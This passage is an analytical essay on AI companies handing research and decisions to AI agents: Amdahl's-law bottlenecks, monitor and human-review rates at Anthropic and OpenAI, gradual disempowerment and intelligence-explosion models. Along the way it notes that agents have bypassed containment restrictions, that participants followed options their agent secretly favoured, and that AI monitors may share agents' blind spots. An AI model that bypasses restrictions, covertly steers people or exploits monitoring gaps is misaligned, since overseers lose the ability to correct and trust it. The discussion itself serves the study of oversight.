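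The game favours agreement, so people could sensibly adopt the majority's words without trusting an AI, which makes the result hard to guard against. In the main experiment, Chen and colleagues did not instruct the agents to win people over. The agents described the shape in similar ways from the start and changed their descriptions less than people did. Capping how far each person follows an AI's advice would not have prevented this, because some of the agents' phrases would have reached that person through other people.

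## Why organisations hand decisions to AI

While a person can come to rely on an AI without deciding to, organisations more often hand over work on purpose. A common reason is that people have become the slowest part of the process.

### The bottleneck argument

The computer engineer Gene Amdahl argued in 1967 that speeding up one part of a computation helps less than one might hope, because the other parts still take as long as before. The same arithmetic applies to an office. If AI takes over a share p of the work, measured by the time it used to take, and does it s times as fast, then

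speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose a project takes a team 1,000 hours, one step after another, and an AI does whatever it takes over 100 times as fast:

| Share automated | Human hours | AI hours | Total hours | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 1 |
| 50% | 500 | 5 | 505 | 2 |
| 90% | 100 | 9 | 109 | 9 |
| 99% | 10 | 9.9 | 19.9 | 50 |
| All | 0 | 10 | 10 | 100 |

As AI automates more of a project, automating each remaining hour of human work increases output by more. Without AI, a team that works 2,000 hours a year finishes two projects, and automating one hour of each would gain it about 0.002 of a project a year. Once only ten human hours are left in each project, the team finishes about 100 a year, and automating one more hour of each gains it another five. If a manager spends those ten hours reading and approving proposals, her work takes up half the time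 each project takes.

Pistillo and colleagues, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, use this argument to explain what they call handoff, in which AI companies delegate their research and development, including the decisions involved, to AI agents. They quote Anthropic's report that its Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time "idly waiting for human input". If all that waiting held up the work, removing it would make the work five times as fast. The real gain is probably smaller, because users can easily leave a session open over lunch, and they may be busy with several others.

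Amdahl's law also treats each human step as pure delay, although a check that catches a mistake can save time. In the example, the last ten hours might all be checks, and dropping them would cut the project from 19.9 hours to 10. Even if nearly half of the team's projects then failed and had to be run again, it would still save time overall. So when work is this quick to repeat, speed gives a company little reason to keep a check. A better reason is that some mistakes, such as releasing a dangerous model, can't be fixed by running the project again. Much of the harm from such mistakes would fall on people outside the company, who have no say in whether it keeps the check.

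Hiring more reviewers lets a company approve more projects at once and so finish more of them, but each project still waits just as long for approval.

How much an organisation loses by waiting depends on what its rivals are doing. Pistillo and colleagues quote Anthropic's view that once models help to build their successors, an early advantage could compound "into a durable lead in AI itself". Anthropic also argues that a pause by one company would only change who was ahead, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. A company that wants to carry on has an interest in believing this, but the argument could still be correct, and rivals that accept it will behave in much the same way. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that Anthropic says it would slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the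 same.

### Handoff at AI companies

AI companies are the best-measured case of organisations handing work to AI, though most of the measurements come from the companies themselves. Pistillo and colleagues distinguish between handing off execution, review and decisions. If an agent rewrites part of a training program, writing the code is execution, checking it is review, and choosing to train a new model with it is a decision.

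Organisations have gone furthest in handing execution to AI. Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 90% of the code the company now merges into its codebase. OpenAI reports that its research organisation uses 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour. Both figures measure the quantity of work rather than its quality, so OpenAI's figure rises when an agent does a job badly and has to repeat it.

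The research group Epoch AI offers a more informative measure. Its *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* divides AI research into more than sixty tasks and rates each from 0 to 5 by how far AI automates it. Anthropic has applied the scale to its own work. At automation level 0 (AL0), AI plays no part. At AL3, "AI collaborates", agents do large parts of a task under close direction, while people make the decisions and put the parts together. At AL4, "AI leads", agents do most of a task from a high-level request, and people supervise, correct and approve. At AL5, AI would find a problem, decide what to do about it, and build, test and deploy a solution without any human involvement.

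Suppose a researcher wants to know why a new model has become worse at arithmetic. At AL3, she tells the agent which tests to run, reads the results and chooses the next test. At AL4, she asks the question and later gets an explanation and a proposed fix, which she approves or sends back.

Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none of the work Anthropic measured had reached AL5.

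Anthropic calculated these shares from internal records such as Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges there is no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work is risky. The rise since February is too large for a modest bias in the ratings to explain. The level in August is less certain, because the boundary between AL3 and AL4 is blurry and a generous rater would move a lot of work across it.

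An average can also hide areas where people have handed nearly everything over to AI. Pistillo and colleagues point out that agents might lead every task in one line of research while people remain involved in most of the company's work. They want companies to report such cases separately.

Outsiders can check little of this. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, says public evidence on automated AI research depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies". One exception is an assessment of Anthropic by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, though whether automated AI research can keep accelerating itself is a separate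 question. Anthropic redacted a lot of the assessment, and one of its founders accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* reports that the company also plans to bring in outside evaluators and give them access comparable to its employees'.

### How much people still review

About 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August 2026. An AI monitor checks each action before the agent carries it out, and blocked about one action in 47,000. Another AI monitor later reads transcripts of the agents' work. It flags around 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of these reach a person.

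Pistillo and colleagues used these numbers to estimate what share of agent activity people review. Anthropic doesn't publish the total number of transcripts, but it says the monitor flags one or two in every thousand. The total must therefore be between 50 and 100 million a week, and people read at most one in a million of them. For OpenAI, the researchers infer from the company's reports that between 0.001% and 0.01% of its coding agents' sessions went to a person for review.

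These shares cover dedicated safety review but not engineers' review of code written by their own agents. At Anthropic, agents now write so much code that human review has become the bottleneck, The Next Web reports. People there thus seem to spend a lot of time checking what the agents produce and almost none checking how they produced it. Pistillo and colleagues quote an admission in one of Anthropic's own safety documents that teams "may accept code changes they don't fully understand", so checking the output alone might not be enough.

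Having people review only a tiny share of cases can work if the monitoring software rarely misses anything serious. Banks, for example, have software watch for fraud, and staff look at very few card payments. But an AI monitor may miss the same problems as the agents it watches, and then human reviewers will never see the cases that matter. Companies have let outsiders test their monitors by planting bad behaviour in real records, but Pistillo and colleagues found no published test of the human reviewers.

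Human review can also be too slow. In one incident at OpenAI, a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began looking at it three minutes later. The company stopped the run two and a half hours after that. A surge of flags would lengthen such delays. If an incident produced 5,000 flags needing human review, reviewers handling 50 a week would take almost two years to clear them, though they would presumably work faster in an emergency.

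A company could avoid the delay by letting an AI stop the run. This would hand over another decision, but a fairly safe one, since people can usually restart a run stopped by mistake. Letting an AI approve a release is much riskier because the company may be unable to take the model back.

### Who still makes the decisions

People still make the decisions that matter most. Pistillo and colleagues found that people both set the direction of research and authorize steps that would be costly or hard to reverse, such as a large training run or a release. The report's summary nevertheless says that companies increasingly hand safety assessments and deployment decisions to agents, based on Claude leading 26% of the work. But people approve the output of that work, so the figure doesn't support the claim.

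The report has better evidence of an early shift towards AI making decisions. In one Anthropic project, agents designed every experiment, and a person's only meaningful role was to choose the direction. However, METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training by itself, according to Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish.

In 1997 the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguished formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A boss who knows much less than her subordinate, and trusts him to want roughly what she wants, does best to approve whatever he proposes. She may also gain by not interfering, because he will work harder on his proposals if he expects her to accept them. An AI agent may not need that encouragement, but it can easily have more information than its boss. If a research director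 approves a training run after reading an AI's summary of tests that other AIs ran, she has formal authority, but the AIs have much of the real authority.

An agent that can use computing power for experiments without asking will decide part of a company's research direction by choosing which ones to run. Pistillo and colleagues therefore want companies to disclose how much computing power agents can use at their own discretion.

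### Reserved decisions and planted flaws

Pistillo and colleagues propose that companies list the decisions they will always leave to people. These might include:

- approving a costly training run;
- deploying a model inside or outside the company;
- weakening the oversight of agents;
- pausing development, or shutting an agent down.

Anthropic has said that it is considering requiring "human review and approval of certain decisions", but not which ones.

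Reserving a few decisions for people adds little time at first. In the 1,000-hour project, keeping one human hour for a final decision raises the total from 10 hours to about 11. But if AI became ten times faster again, the same hour would double the total, from one hour to about two. Companies will therefore face more pressure to shorten the list of reserved decisions as AI improves, and a company that draws up its list now should expect to hear good arguments for doing so.

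Reserving a decision for people is of little use if they approve whatever the agents propose. In one trial, participants chose the option their agent secretly favoured 86% of the time, which gives some reason to fear this. Pistillo and colleagues suggest that companies should plant flawed proposals among the real ones and report how many the staff reject. American airport security already tests screeners in a similar way, by adding fake images of weapons to the X-rays they check. Clinical laboratories must also test samples whose results the examiners already know.

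Airport screeners check so many bags that planting weapons for a few weeks can show how good they are at finding them. A company might make only a dozen major release decisions a year. If it plants three flawed proposals and its staff reject all three, the result rules out very little, because reviewers who catch only 37% of such flaws would do the same about one time in 20. Staff could also get a perfect score by rejecting everything, so the company must count the sound proposals they reject too. Someone also has to write flaws as subtle as those a misaligned agent might hide, without alerting the staff, because people who suspect a test tend to behave differently, as Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge.

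The method would work better on smaller approvals, such as permission to run an experiment, because they are common enough to give a reliable score. It would at least show which managers approve everything. Pistillo and colleagues also want companies to report every case in which an agent made a decision reserved for humans, because agents have already bypassed restrictions meant to contain them.

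### Gradual disempowerment

AI companies are unusual in knowing a lot about AI and worrying about losing control of it, but other organisations face just as much pressure to delegate decisions to it. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues ask what would happen if firms, governments and media all gave in to that pressure and no AI tried to seize power.

Kulveit and colleagues ask why economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well. Part of the reason is that people deliberately influence them, for instance by voting or choosing what to buy. The rest, they argue, is that these systems have always needed people to run them. It is easy to overlook how much this has helped, because nobody has ever seen a large economy or state that didn't need people. If AI removed that need, votes and purchases would also have less influence, and the systems could drift away from what people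 want. People might end up unable to influence anything important, or even to secure what they need to live.

Firms pay wages because they need workers. The workers spend their wages, so firms sell them bread, houses and holidays. If AI did the work, most of the income would go to the AI's owners. Firms would then have more reason to make chips and power stations for one another and less reason to make things for people who could no longer pay.

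States need people to pay taxes, fight and do clerical work. A government whose soldiers refuse to fire on a crowd has to negotiate with the crowd, but it wouldn't have to if its soldiers were machines. The nearest precedent for a state that needs its people less is probably the oil state, which can fund itself without taxing its citizens much and often takes little notice of them. Norway is an exception because it was already a stable democracy when it found oil. This suggests good institutions can survive after a government stops needing its people's money, although Norway still needed its people to run the government.

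Armies have a stronger reason than firms to keep people from slowing down decisions, since the slower side may lose a war. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, count gradual disempowerment among the risks of military AI. They describe an American command strategy to "sense, make sense, and act". AI is central to the second step, where it organizes incoming information so that commanders can decide faster. Commanders still give the orders, but they depend on AI for the facts.

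Songs, jokes and religions have so far spread only through people who found some value in them. A belief that ruined everyone who held it would usually have died out with them. If AI systems wrote most of what people read, and much of what other AI systems read, ideas could spread without benefiting anyone. The game in which AI agents' descriptions of a shape took over whole groups is a very small, harmless example.

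A failure in one system could also make the others worse. Owners of AI could use their wealth to influence laws, those laws could protect their wealth, and the media could persuade everyone else that this was fair.

People have influence over organisations that need their work, including AI companies. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of AI companies signed an open statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. A company has reason to listen to its researchers while it can't build models without them. If AI agents did all the research, the company could ignore the same statement more easily.

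### Objections and replies

Being needed explains less about how well people are treated than Kulveit and colleagues suggest. Plantations needed their slaves and treated them terribly. Workers have benefited from being able to refuse to work, which slaves could do only at great risk. Societies also look after many people whose labour they don't need, such as the very old, but the people who pay for this do so because they love them or expect to be old themselves, and they have the power to insist on it. Both examples suggest that people's power to refuse and insist is what needs protecting. Being needed is one source of that power, and a law or constitution can be another, provided somebody still enforces it.

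Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organization Redwood Research, made a different objection in a comment on the paper. He doubted that people would lose power in this way if developers could align each AI system with its designers' intentions at little extra cost. People could then have AI systems that looked after their interests and warned them if they were losing influence. Jan Kulveit replied that Greenblatt was overestimating how much control individuals have even now. He argued that chief executives and prime ministers often serve the institutions they are supposed to lead.

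The example of the manager in the 1,000-hour project supports Kulveit's reply. Suppose her AI adviser is perfectly aligned with her and tells her truthfully that each hour she spends on approvals means the company completes five fewer projects a year, and that two competitors have already stopped checking. She might prefer that every company kept checking, but she can't bring that about by checking alone. An aligned adviser would help more if it could also help her reach an agreement with the competitors and verify that they kept it. Greenblatt's objection is therefore stronger if alignment makes such agreements easier, which seems possible but is hardly guaranteed.

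Economists have questioned whether people would lose their income. Noah Smith argued in 2024 that people could keep well-paid jobs even if AI were better at everything. Computing power is limited, so it would be most profitable to use it where AI's advantage over people was greatest and leave the remaining work to them. This principle, called comparative advantage, implies that people would have work, but not that they could live on what it paid. If using an AI for a clerk's job costs a dollar a day, including what the computers could have earned on other work, nobody will pay the clerk much more than that. Smith's conclusion depends on computing power staying scarce enough to keep that cost high. Even a well-paid clerk may have no influence over what his employer does.

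People might also notice what was happening and stop it. Sienicki and Sienicki divide permanent disempowerment into three steps, in which authority passes to AI, people lose meaningful agency, and then they lose any realistic way of getting it back. They insist that each step needs its own evidence. The figures from AI companies are almost all about the first step, and even there they show agents taking over much more work than authority. Evidence for the last step could arrive too late to be of use. That doesn't make the step any more likely, but it is a good reason to watch for earlier signs, such as a ministry that no longer employs anyone who can write a budget.

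### The Delphi study

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study in which 272 AI experts estimated how much harm each of 24 risks would do over the next five years. The study ran in late 2025 and had three rounds. The experts answered the same questions in each round, saw one another's anonymous answers and reasons, and could change their minds. One of the risks was the loss of human agency, which includes people handing key decisions to AI.

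The experts did not rank loss of human agency among the five most severe risks. In a scenario where governments and companies took practical steps to reduce the risks, they gave every risk more than a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, and five risks more than 10%. Loss of human agency was not one of those five, so their estimate for it was between 5% and 10%. They defined a catastrophe as harm on the scale of more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or damage to civilization that is hard to quantify, such as the worldwide collapse of democracy.

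These numbers are averages of personal opinions, and Saeri and colleagues warn against reading them as real-world frequencies. They also note that the experts may have concentrated on the harms that were easiest to count, which would tend to lower loss of agency's ranking. The five-year limit probably does the same, since a gradual process might do most of its damage after 2030. The experts also gave their answers before Claude led even 1% of Anthropic's research.

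The experts were more worried about the pressure to hand decisions to AI. They rated competition between AI developers and between states as the most severe risk, tied with dangerous AI capabilities, at 3.49 on a scale from 1 to 5. They gave it a 16.6% chance of causing a catastrophe if nobody did anything new. With practical steps to reduce the risks, that chance fell to 10% or less, so they apparently thought governments and companies could do something about competition. The chance for inequality and unemployment stayed above 10% even with those steps.

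## The argument for an intelligence explosion

Organisations can hand over work to AI only as fast as AI becomes able to do it. Until recently, people did nearly all the research that makes AI more capable, so they set the pace of progress. If AI systems took over that research, each improvement would make them better at designing and building their more capable successors. This process, called recursive self-improvement, could cause an intelligence explosion, a rapid and self-reinforcing rise in AI capability.

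People use "recursive self-improvement" very loosely, as two researchers complain in a note published by METR (2026). Some apply it to any use of AI in AI research, others only to AI research done without people, and others only to progress that keeps speeding up. An AI company whose engineers use AI to write code meets the loosest definition, but its progress won't necessarily keep speeding up.

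### Good's argument and Chalmers's version

Set out in steps, Good's 1965 argument is:

1. People can build an ultraintelligent machine, which surpasses them at everything intellectual, including designing machines.
2. So it could design a machine better than itself.
3. The better machine could do the same, and so on.
4. So there would be an intelligence explosion.

Step 2 is fairly secure. The first such machine is the best that people could design, so a better designer should be able to improve on it. Step 3 is weaker, because each improvement may be smaller than the last or take longer. Gains of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on continue forever but never add up to more than 1. Good wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) argues that it may not, if ideas become harder to find or the research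 has to wait for something AI can't supply.

The philosopher David Chalmers gave a more careful version in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010):

1. There will be AI, meaning a system about as intelligent as a person.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+, a system more intelligent than any person.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++, a system as far beyond the cleverest person as that person is beyond a mouse.
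4. So there will be AI++.

Chalmers added "absent defeaters" to each line of his argument. A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems from using their ability to build others, such as a war or a decision not to. He allowed centuries for AI to arrive and decades for each later step, so his conclusion is compatible with a rather slow explosion.

Premise 1 is less controversial than it was in 2010, but in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, the futurist Ramez Naam points out that the most powerful models need far more training data than people do and learn poorly from experience.

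Chalmers defended premise 2 by arguing that people would probably create AI by an extendible method, one they could easily improve to get a more intelligent system. Having children is not extendible, since parents can't get a cleverer child by doing more of the same. An AI trained only to imitate people might also stop at about their level. But developers can train AI on problems whose answers a computer can check, and Naam, who is sceptical about an explosion, accepts that this has already produced superhuman performance in games and is now producing it in the most formal parts of mathematics.

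The argument depends mostly on premise 3. Chalmers supported it with a proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence "always lead to proportionate" increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. If a system that is 10% more capable makes 10% more progress each year, its capability grows by the same percentage every year, which is exponential growth. But according to a post on a blog at Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, exponential growth need not be an explosion, since a savings account that pays 1% interest also grows exponentially. *Why AI may not foom*, a post on an online forum, gets a much sharper take-off by adding a second quantity, knowledge of how to improve a mind, and letting ability and knowledge each grow in proportion to both. The outcome therefore depends on how ability feeds back into research.

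### Optimization power and recalcitrance

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom expressed the speed of an intelligence explosion as a ratio:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the design effort that goes into improving the system, weighted by the quality of that effort. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve further. While people do the research, optimization power grows about as fast as companies can hire. Once the system does most of the research on itself, optimization power rises with its intelligence. If recalcitrance stays constant, the system's intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance falls, the growth rate rises. If recalcitrance doubles whenever intelligence does, intelligence increases by the same amount each year.

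Bostrom gave reasons why recalcitrance might be low at the crucial point. For example, one missing insight might hold AI back for years while everything else it needed was ready. But the ratio of optimization power to recalcitrance is close to a definition of the rate of improvement, so it can't show that an explosion will happen. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky called the key issue the returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much ability a system gains by using its existing ability to improve itself.

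### The software feedback model

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), turned those returns into a number that researchers can try to measure. Because new chip factories take years to build, they asked how fast AI could improve on existing chips by improving only its own software. Software capability, S, is the amount of useful AI work that a fixed stock of chips can do. If S doubles, the same data centre can do the work of twice as many AI researchers.

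Let Q be the total research effort put into the software so far. Eth and Davidson define r as the number of times S doubles when Q doubles once, so S is proportional to Q^r.

To double S, Q has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), because raising 2^(1/r) to the power r gives 2. The same is true of the next doubling, which starts from a Q that is already 2^(1/r) times as large. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the one before. But if AI does all the research, it also works twice as fast after each doubling. So each doubling takes

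2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the last.

If r is 1.4, each doubling needs 1.64 times as much research as the last, and AI that works twice as fast finishes it in 0.82 of the time. Growth accelerates. If r is 0.7, each doubling needs 2.69 times as much research and takes 1.35 times as long, so growth fades. When r is exactly 1, every doubling takes the same time. Suppose the first doubling takes 100 days:

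| r | Second doubling | Fifth doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 82 days | 45 days | 17 days | 480 days |
| 1 | 100 days | 100 days | 100 days | 1,000 days |
| 0.7 | 135 days | 328 days | 1,449 days | 5,350 days |

With r at 1.4, the doubling times add up to no more than 557 days however many doublings there are, so the software would become infinitely capable in about a year and a half. No real software could do this, so r must fall at some point. With r at 0.7, AI would still become eight times as capable in the first 14 months, so even a process that slows down can bring a great deal of change early on. When r is only slightly above 1, the acceleration is hard to see. At 1.05, each doubling takes 3% less time than the last.

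### Estimates of r

Researchers can estimate r by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. Cunningham and colleagues assume that both have tripled each year, which gives an r of 1, exactly on the boundary.

Each of those growth rates is very uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that algorithms become 3, 3.5 or 10 times as efficient each year. Another estimate they cite, for pretraining alone (the first and largest stage of training), is only 1.5 times for small models and 2.5 times for the largest. If effort triples each year, these figures imply values of r from about 0.4 to 2.1. Each doubling would take more than three times as long as the last at the low end, and 0.7 times as long at the high end. In 2025 Davidson and Thomas Houlden used a wider range, from 0.4 to 3.6, with a central value of 1.2.

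Recent research effort is also hard to measure because it now includes work by AI. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power spent on running coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months, but outsiders don't know how large the share was at the start. If total effort is now growing much faster than threefold a year without a matching rise in progress, r is lower than the older figures suggest.

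### Diminishing returns

The philosopher David Thorstad made one of the fullest cases against the argument in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). He thinks a claim this extraordinary needs very strong evidence, and that the evidence from other fields mostly counts against it because good ideas become harder to find. His examples include computer chips, where the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues had calculated that doubling density took more than 18 times as many researchers in the 2010s as in the early 1970s.

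But diminishing returns don't rule out an explosion. Research effort rose 18-fold, a little over four doublings, while chip density doubled about twenty times, which implies an r of roughly 5. Growth in chips didn't explode, because denser chips didn't do the research. In the software model, an r of 1.4 already allows for each doubling to take 64% more research than the last. Thorstad's argument works only if returns diminish fast enough to push r below 1, and the chip figures don't show this.

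AI research may well have faster-diminishing returns than chip design. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* reports that Luis Garicano and Alex Imas estimated an economic model of AI research and concluded that ideas in the field are probably getting harder to find. They also found that each unit of progress has cost more than the last.

Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the things engineers know how to improve. For example, each doubling of a chess program's computing power adds only a roughly constant number of rating points. This shows that doubling S need not make an AI twice as intelligent in any ordinary sense. But the model requires only that the AI do twice as much research, and running twice as many copies might achieve that. A modest gain in intelligence could also help a lot if it meant abandoning bad ideas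 a month sooner. Cunningham and colleagues say that the returns to intelligence are still poorly understood.

### Scarce compute for experiments

AI systems that do research need computing power to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went on experiments and other training that did not directly produce a released model. If a data centre can train only ten test models at a time, doubling the number of AI researchers may just double the queue. The AI researchers also run on chips that could otherwise train test models.

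Better researchers could respond by running fewer, smaller and better-chosen experiments. How much this would help depends on how easily thinking can replace testing. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure this in 2025 using variation in the relative prices of researchers and computing power, but Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

A shortage of computing power could also limit the gains from better algorithms, since some help only in very large training runs. In an extreme version that Cunningham and colleagues describe, capability equals T multiplied by the smaller of A and T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the computing power used for training. If T stays at 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability, but raising it from 100 to 1,000 has no effect.

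Past progress has relied heavily on algorithms of this kind. Cunningham and colleagues suggest this may be because computing power grew so fast that researchers had little reason to look for others. If so, AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips might find algorithms suited to that stock.

A company with better AI can also earn or raise more money and buy more chips. This would ease the shortage, though more slowly than a software improvement that takes effect the same day. Chips also need somewhere to run, and local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 data-centre projects in America in the first three months of 2026.

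### Tasks that resist automation

The software model assumes that AI does all the research. If people still have to do some of it, they can delay the rest, like the manager who had to approve every project.

Cunningham and colleagues give a software example in which training a model involves two processes that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI cut that process's computing needs to zero, training would still use half as much computing power as before, so overall efficiency would only double. Progress would speed up for a while and then stall, which they call a growth spurt.

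*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that helps pick apples. If the robot can reach only the low branches, the first day's harvest is large, but then people must pick the remaining apples about as slowly as before. So an agent's first results may be weak evidence about its later ones.

METR looked for this limit with the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. According to The Decoder, 82 successive improvements had made training 33 times as fast, and at the stage METR studied, people needed about 16 hours of work for each further 1% improvement. METR gave six AI models a highly optimized version and up to $10,000 each, and they made only small contributions. This was a hard test because earlier entrants had already found most of the easy improvements, but research at the frontier of AI may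 be similar.

The reply is that AI can solve increasingly difficult research problems. Anthropic compared its models with human researchers on decisions about what to do next in AI research. Its 2025 models did better half the time, and by April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time. Although this was the company's own comparison, it concerned research judgment, which many people had expected AI to acquire late. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel also argues, in a passage quoted by Noahpinion, that AI research resembles mathematics, where AI went from unreliable addition in 2023 to a reported solution of a famous open problem in 2026. The analogy is weaker for ideas that take an expensive training run to test, since a computer can check a formal proof cheaply.

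Alternatively, AI might speed up only research whose results are easy to check. Cunningham and colleagues think this kind of narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than one across all capabilities. It could produce AI that is superb at writing software and scoring well on benchmarks but lacks good judgment about people or politics. That would not be superintelligence in Bostrom's sense. But the narrow system might discover a better way for AI to learn, which could spread the gains to other domains.

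### Physical limits

Some software is already near its limit. If the low-level programs that run on chips use 50% of the chips' theoretical speed, research can make them at most twice as fast. Every kind of software has some limit, so r must eventually fall below 1, and the explosion must stop.

This objection is more about how far an explosion could go than whether one could start. The ten doublings in the table would make software about 1,000 times as capable. Cunningham and colleagues note that the computing power needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, had fallen 700-fold by 2026. Ten doublings would be only slightly more progress than people made on that measure in seven years, and with r at 1.4, AI would complete them in 16 months. Naam's point that AI needs far more training data than people do also suggests that there is plenty of room for improvement.

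### How strong the loop was in 2026

Cunningham and colleagues estimated whether the feedback was strong enough to sustain an acceleration without more researchers or chips. They multiplied three quantities: the return to research (r), the rise in research effort when AI becomes more capable, and the rise in capability when software improves. The acceleration sustains itself if the product is more than 1.

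They measure capability by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. By their figures, doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points. With r at 1, the loop sustains itself if those 4.5 points also double research effort, an increase of about 15% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scored one point more than Opus 4.7, so under these assumptions Anthropic would have met the condition if switching to Opus 4.8 had made its research 15% more productive.

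The actual figure seems to have been lower. In early 2025 there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster. About 16 points later, Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them four times as productive, a gain of 9% per point. At that rate, doubling software efficiency raises research effort by a little under 50%, so the strength of the loop is a little under 0.6. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff's estimate is probably too high. But 9% is an average over the period, and they expect the current figure to be higher and still rising. Two of them write in the METR note that they can't rule out "an extended and rapid acceleration".

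Naam thinks the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times as strong to sustain itself, while the estimate by Cunningham and colleagues implies less than twice as strong. Much of this gap could depend on which productivity reports one believes. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains from AI of 1.4 to 2 times. If the calculation used that range instead of a fourfold gain, the loop would have to be about 3.5 to 7 times as strong, much closer to Naam's figure.

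Naam's best evidence in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* comes from OpenAI, which published how often its models completed real research tasks without human help. They succeeded in 86% of tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. Naam estimates that they reached 80% success on tasks of about 15 minutes and did no better in July than in the months before. Extrapolating from benchmarks, he would have expected GPT-5.6 Sol, one of OpenAI's models, to reach 80% success on tasks of about four hours. He adds that the real-world figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

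Naam accepts that benchmark tasks are the tidier of the two kinds. OpenAI's figures are good evidence that AI can't yet do research by itself, but weaker evidence about how much it speeds up human researchers, because a model that needs a hint every 20 minutes can still save a researcher most of her day.

### Whether AI research has sped up

People are poor judges of how much AI helps them. In a trial that METR ran in early 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI tools, though they believed the tools made them faster. METR began a second trial that August, but its *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026) calls the data from that trial an unreliable signal. The programmers' mistake is a reason to discount the fourfold gain at Anthropic, although the tools have improved a great deal since the first trial.

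Other measures don't rely on how productive people feel. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues that this implies each researcher got more than twice as much done, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Some of his colleagues disagree. At OpenAI, the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 in late August, according to a company chart reproduced by Willison (2026). This suggests that OpenAI considers the agents useful, but it doesn't show how much they speed up its research.

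METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most thorough outside check. METR's staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and saw results for unreleased models. Using Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, they found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

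Other reasonable analyses of the same data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests that earlier scores may have understated Anthropic's models, or that other companies tune theirs more closely to benchmarks. METR also cautions, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), that the index may overstate the real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the past year look faster.

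Anthropic's staff told METR that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, twice the gain they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated this as very weak evidence. Also, if work still has to wait for experiments, a company speeds up much less than its employees' tasks do. But if research effort had doubled, the loop would have passed the 15% threshold unless the new model scored more than about 4.5 points above Mythos 5.

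Anthropic's estimates have been somewhat lower than METR's. Its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The card for Haiku 5.5 put it at 1.7 times. According to Infobae, METR says its figure is higher because it included newer, unreleased models.

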